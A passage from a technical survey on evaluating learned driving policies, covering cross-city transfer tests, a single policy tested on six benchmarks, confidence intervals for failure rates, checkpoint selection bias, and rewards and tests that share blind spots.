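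Another experiment shows why tests in one city can be misleading. Wang and colleagues also trained the Boston policy by self-play on Boston scenes, then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the cloned policy but much worse than NOMAD. Held-out scenes from Boston couldn't have shown this, because the policy had practised on similar roads.

NOMAD adapted its policy on the same road network as its test scenes. A developer normally has a map before launching in a city, so the experiment is a fair test of preparing for a known place. But it doesn't show how the adapted policy would drive in a third city, or how much NOMAD would improve a stronger starting policy. The cloned policy it started from failed in almost half of its drives even in its home city.

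### One policy on six benchmarks

A policy can also come to depend on features that all the scenes in one benchmark share. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives some evidence on how well a single model can do across several benchmarks. KE:SAI, a research group that publishes its training methods and models, released the policy in November 2026 and tested it on six benchmarks without changing its weights. According to KE:SAI, earlier models with fully open training recipes either used only one benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each.

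The policy has 68 million parameters and uses a front camera. It learned by imitation alone from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and training took less than a day on eight H100 processors. KE:SAI reports that it performs about as well on each benchmark as the best published policies trained under the same conditions, and better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim.

KE:SAI designed the training to prevent two shortcuts. One is steering towards target points, which mark positions 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the intended route. This is easier than interpreting the camera image, so a policy may do it even when a point lies off the road. If a benchmark always provides accurate points, the shortcut also works in its held-out scenes and becomes visible only when the policy is tested on a benchmark with less accurate ones.

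The training therefore hides each point 91% of the time. All three are hidden in 0.91³, or 75%, of the samples, and in those the policy has to choose its path from the image. The other shortcut is to continue at the current speed, which is usually correct in recorded driving but makes the policy brake too late when the car ahead slows down. To discourage this, the network first learns to recognise its surroundings without receiving its own speed as an input.

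Not all six benchmarks are new to the policy, because its training data include 124 hours from nuPlan and about seven hours from AlpaSim's training scenes. Because KE:SAI used no closed-loop fine-tuning, the results can't show whether reward training makes a policy more dependent on one benchmark. Running a policy like AXE on all six before and after its reward stage would test this, and would also show whether a gain under one scoring formula holds under the other five.

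### How precise a failure rate is

Any test result is an estimate from a limited number of scenes. If a policy fails in 9 of 441 scenes, the size of AXE's validation set, its failure rate is 2.0%. For rare events like this, a common way to calculate the uncertainty is Wilson's interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of scenes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 1.1% to 3.8%. With 200 failures in 10,000 scenes, the rate is also 2.0%, but the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%.

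Comparing two policies scene by scene gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose the old policy fails in 18 of the 441 scenes and the new one in 9, so that their intervals overlap. Suppose also that both fail in six scenes, only the old one fails in twelve, and only the new one fails in three. The comparison then depends on the 15 scenes where their results differ. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to three would occur about 3.5% of the time. Publishing the result for every scene would let other researchers make this calculation.

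These formulas are valid only if the scenes are independent. Ten scenes from the same junction on the same morning give less information than ten from different places. If the 10,000 scenes came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would give about as much information as 5,300 independent scenes, and the interval would widen to about 1.7% to 2.4%.

Results also vary between training runs, and testing on more scenes can't reduce that variation. When Wang and colleagues transferred a policy from Singapore to Boston, five training runs with different random seeds had an average failure rate of 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Testing a single policy on 800 independent drives at that failure rate would give a standard error of only 1.2 points, so in this case the random seed mattered much more than the sample of test scenes.

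Choosing a checkpoint by its test result makes the result look better than it should. If 20 checkpoints all had a true failure rate of 2% and their results on 441 scenes were independent, the one with the fewest failures would fail about four times on average, a rate of 0.9%. Real checkpoints from one training run tend to fail in the same scenes, so the error is usually smaller, but it always favours the chosen checkpoint.

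Wang and colleagues had selected their checkpoints using the 800 test scenes, so they tested those checkpoints again on 800 new ones. The success rates barely changed. Realism scores sometimes improved, probably because the scenes differed. Recorded human drives scored 0.8581 on one Singapore set and 0.8602 on the other, and their scores on the two Pittsburgh sets differed by 0.0053. Small differences in realism therefore mean little when policies are tested on different scenes.

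RAD collided in 30 of 337 scenes, which gives a confidence interval of 6.3% to 12.4% for its collision rate. The whole interval is far below the rate for imitation alone, so the improvement is convincing. However, Gao and colleagues report the same collision rate for RAD when comparing mixes of reward and imitation updates and when comparing it with other systems, so they seem to have used the same scenes to choose the mix and to test it.

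### Faults that carry over to new scenes

More scenes and cleaner splits make the score more reliable, but they don't make it a better measure of driving. If real driving quality could be expressed on the same scale, the error in a policy's training score would have two parts:

training score − real quality = (training score − held-out score) + (held-out score − real quality).

Comparing training and held-out scores shows how much the policy benefited from familiar scenes. It does not show how far the held-out score is from real driving quality, and adding more scenes does not reduce that error.

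Several of the rewards described so far omit red lights, for example. A policy that has learned to run them will do the same in new scenes, which counts as successful generalisation under the reward. If the test doesn't penalise running red lights either, as with DriveRL on nuPlan, the training and held-out scores may match perfectly.

Many of the tests described so far share this weakness. BC-SAC's failure rate counts collisions and departures from the road, the same events its reward penalises. Cornelisse and colleagues trained and tested their policies on reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They acknowledge that it is unclear how closely the policies' driving resembles that of people. AXE and SMART-R1 were also trained with rewards close to the scores used to rank them.

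A measure outside the reward can change which policy looks best on held-out scenes. In NOMAD's Singapore tests, self-play without human data had the highest success rate, at about 99%, but its realism score was well below NOMAD's, and its speeds, accelerations and turns were much less like those of local drivers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the NOMAD checkpoint with the highest success rate, which requires no recordings from the new city. Among the selected checkpoints, success rose by seven percentage points while realism fell by only 0.012. But this method works only because the KL penalty had already kept all of those checkpoints fairly close to human driving. A weaker penalty produced higher success and lower realism, so a developer who also chose the penalty's weight by success would tend to remove the constraint that kept the policy close to human driving.

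Even a separate realism score can hide a decline in one of its parts. During NOMAD's training, the part of the score for staying on the road and keeping a normal distance from its edge rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87, while the part for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The overall score rose because the first change was larger, much as it did when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their traffic model. Reporting the parts separately shows the decline. Wang and colleagues point out that the score also doesn't directly measure signalling, use of the horn or courtesy gestures.

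Testing with unfamiliar simulated drivers has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues paired policies from five separate training runs, and the policies succeeded as often with one another as with copies of themselves (94.3% of the time in both cases at the most successful checkpoint). This is good evidence that no run had developed a private convention. But all five started from the same Boston policy and the same penalty kept them near it, so they could still share habits that confuse Singapore drivers. Success was lower among replayed human drivers, though log replay can't show whether real drivers would have adapted.

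Measures outside the reward can be simple. Route progress showed that BC-SAC had become slower, and jerk showed that RAD had become rougher, although both had fewer accidents. Developers should ideally choose such measures before training and not use them to select the policy, since a measure used for selection is no longer independent. Testing predictability still requires live participants, as in the tests that Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested.
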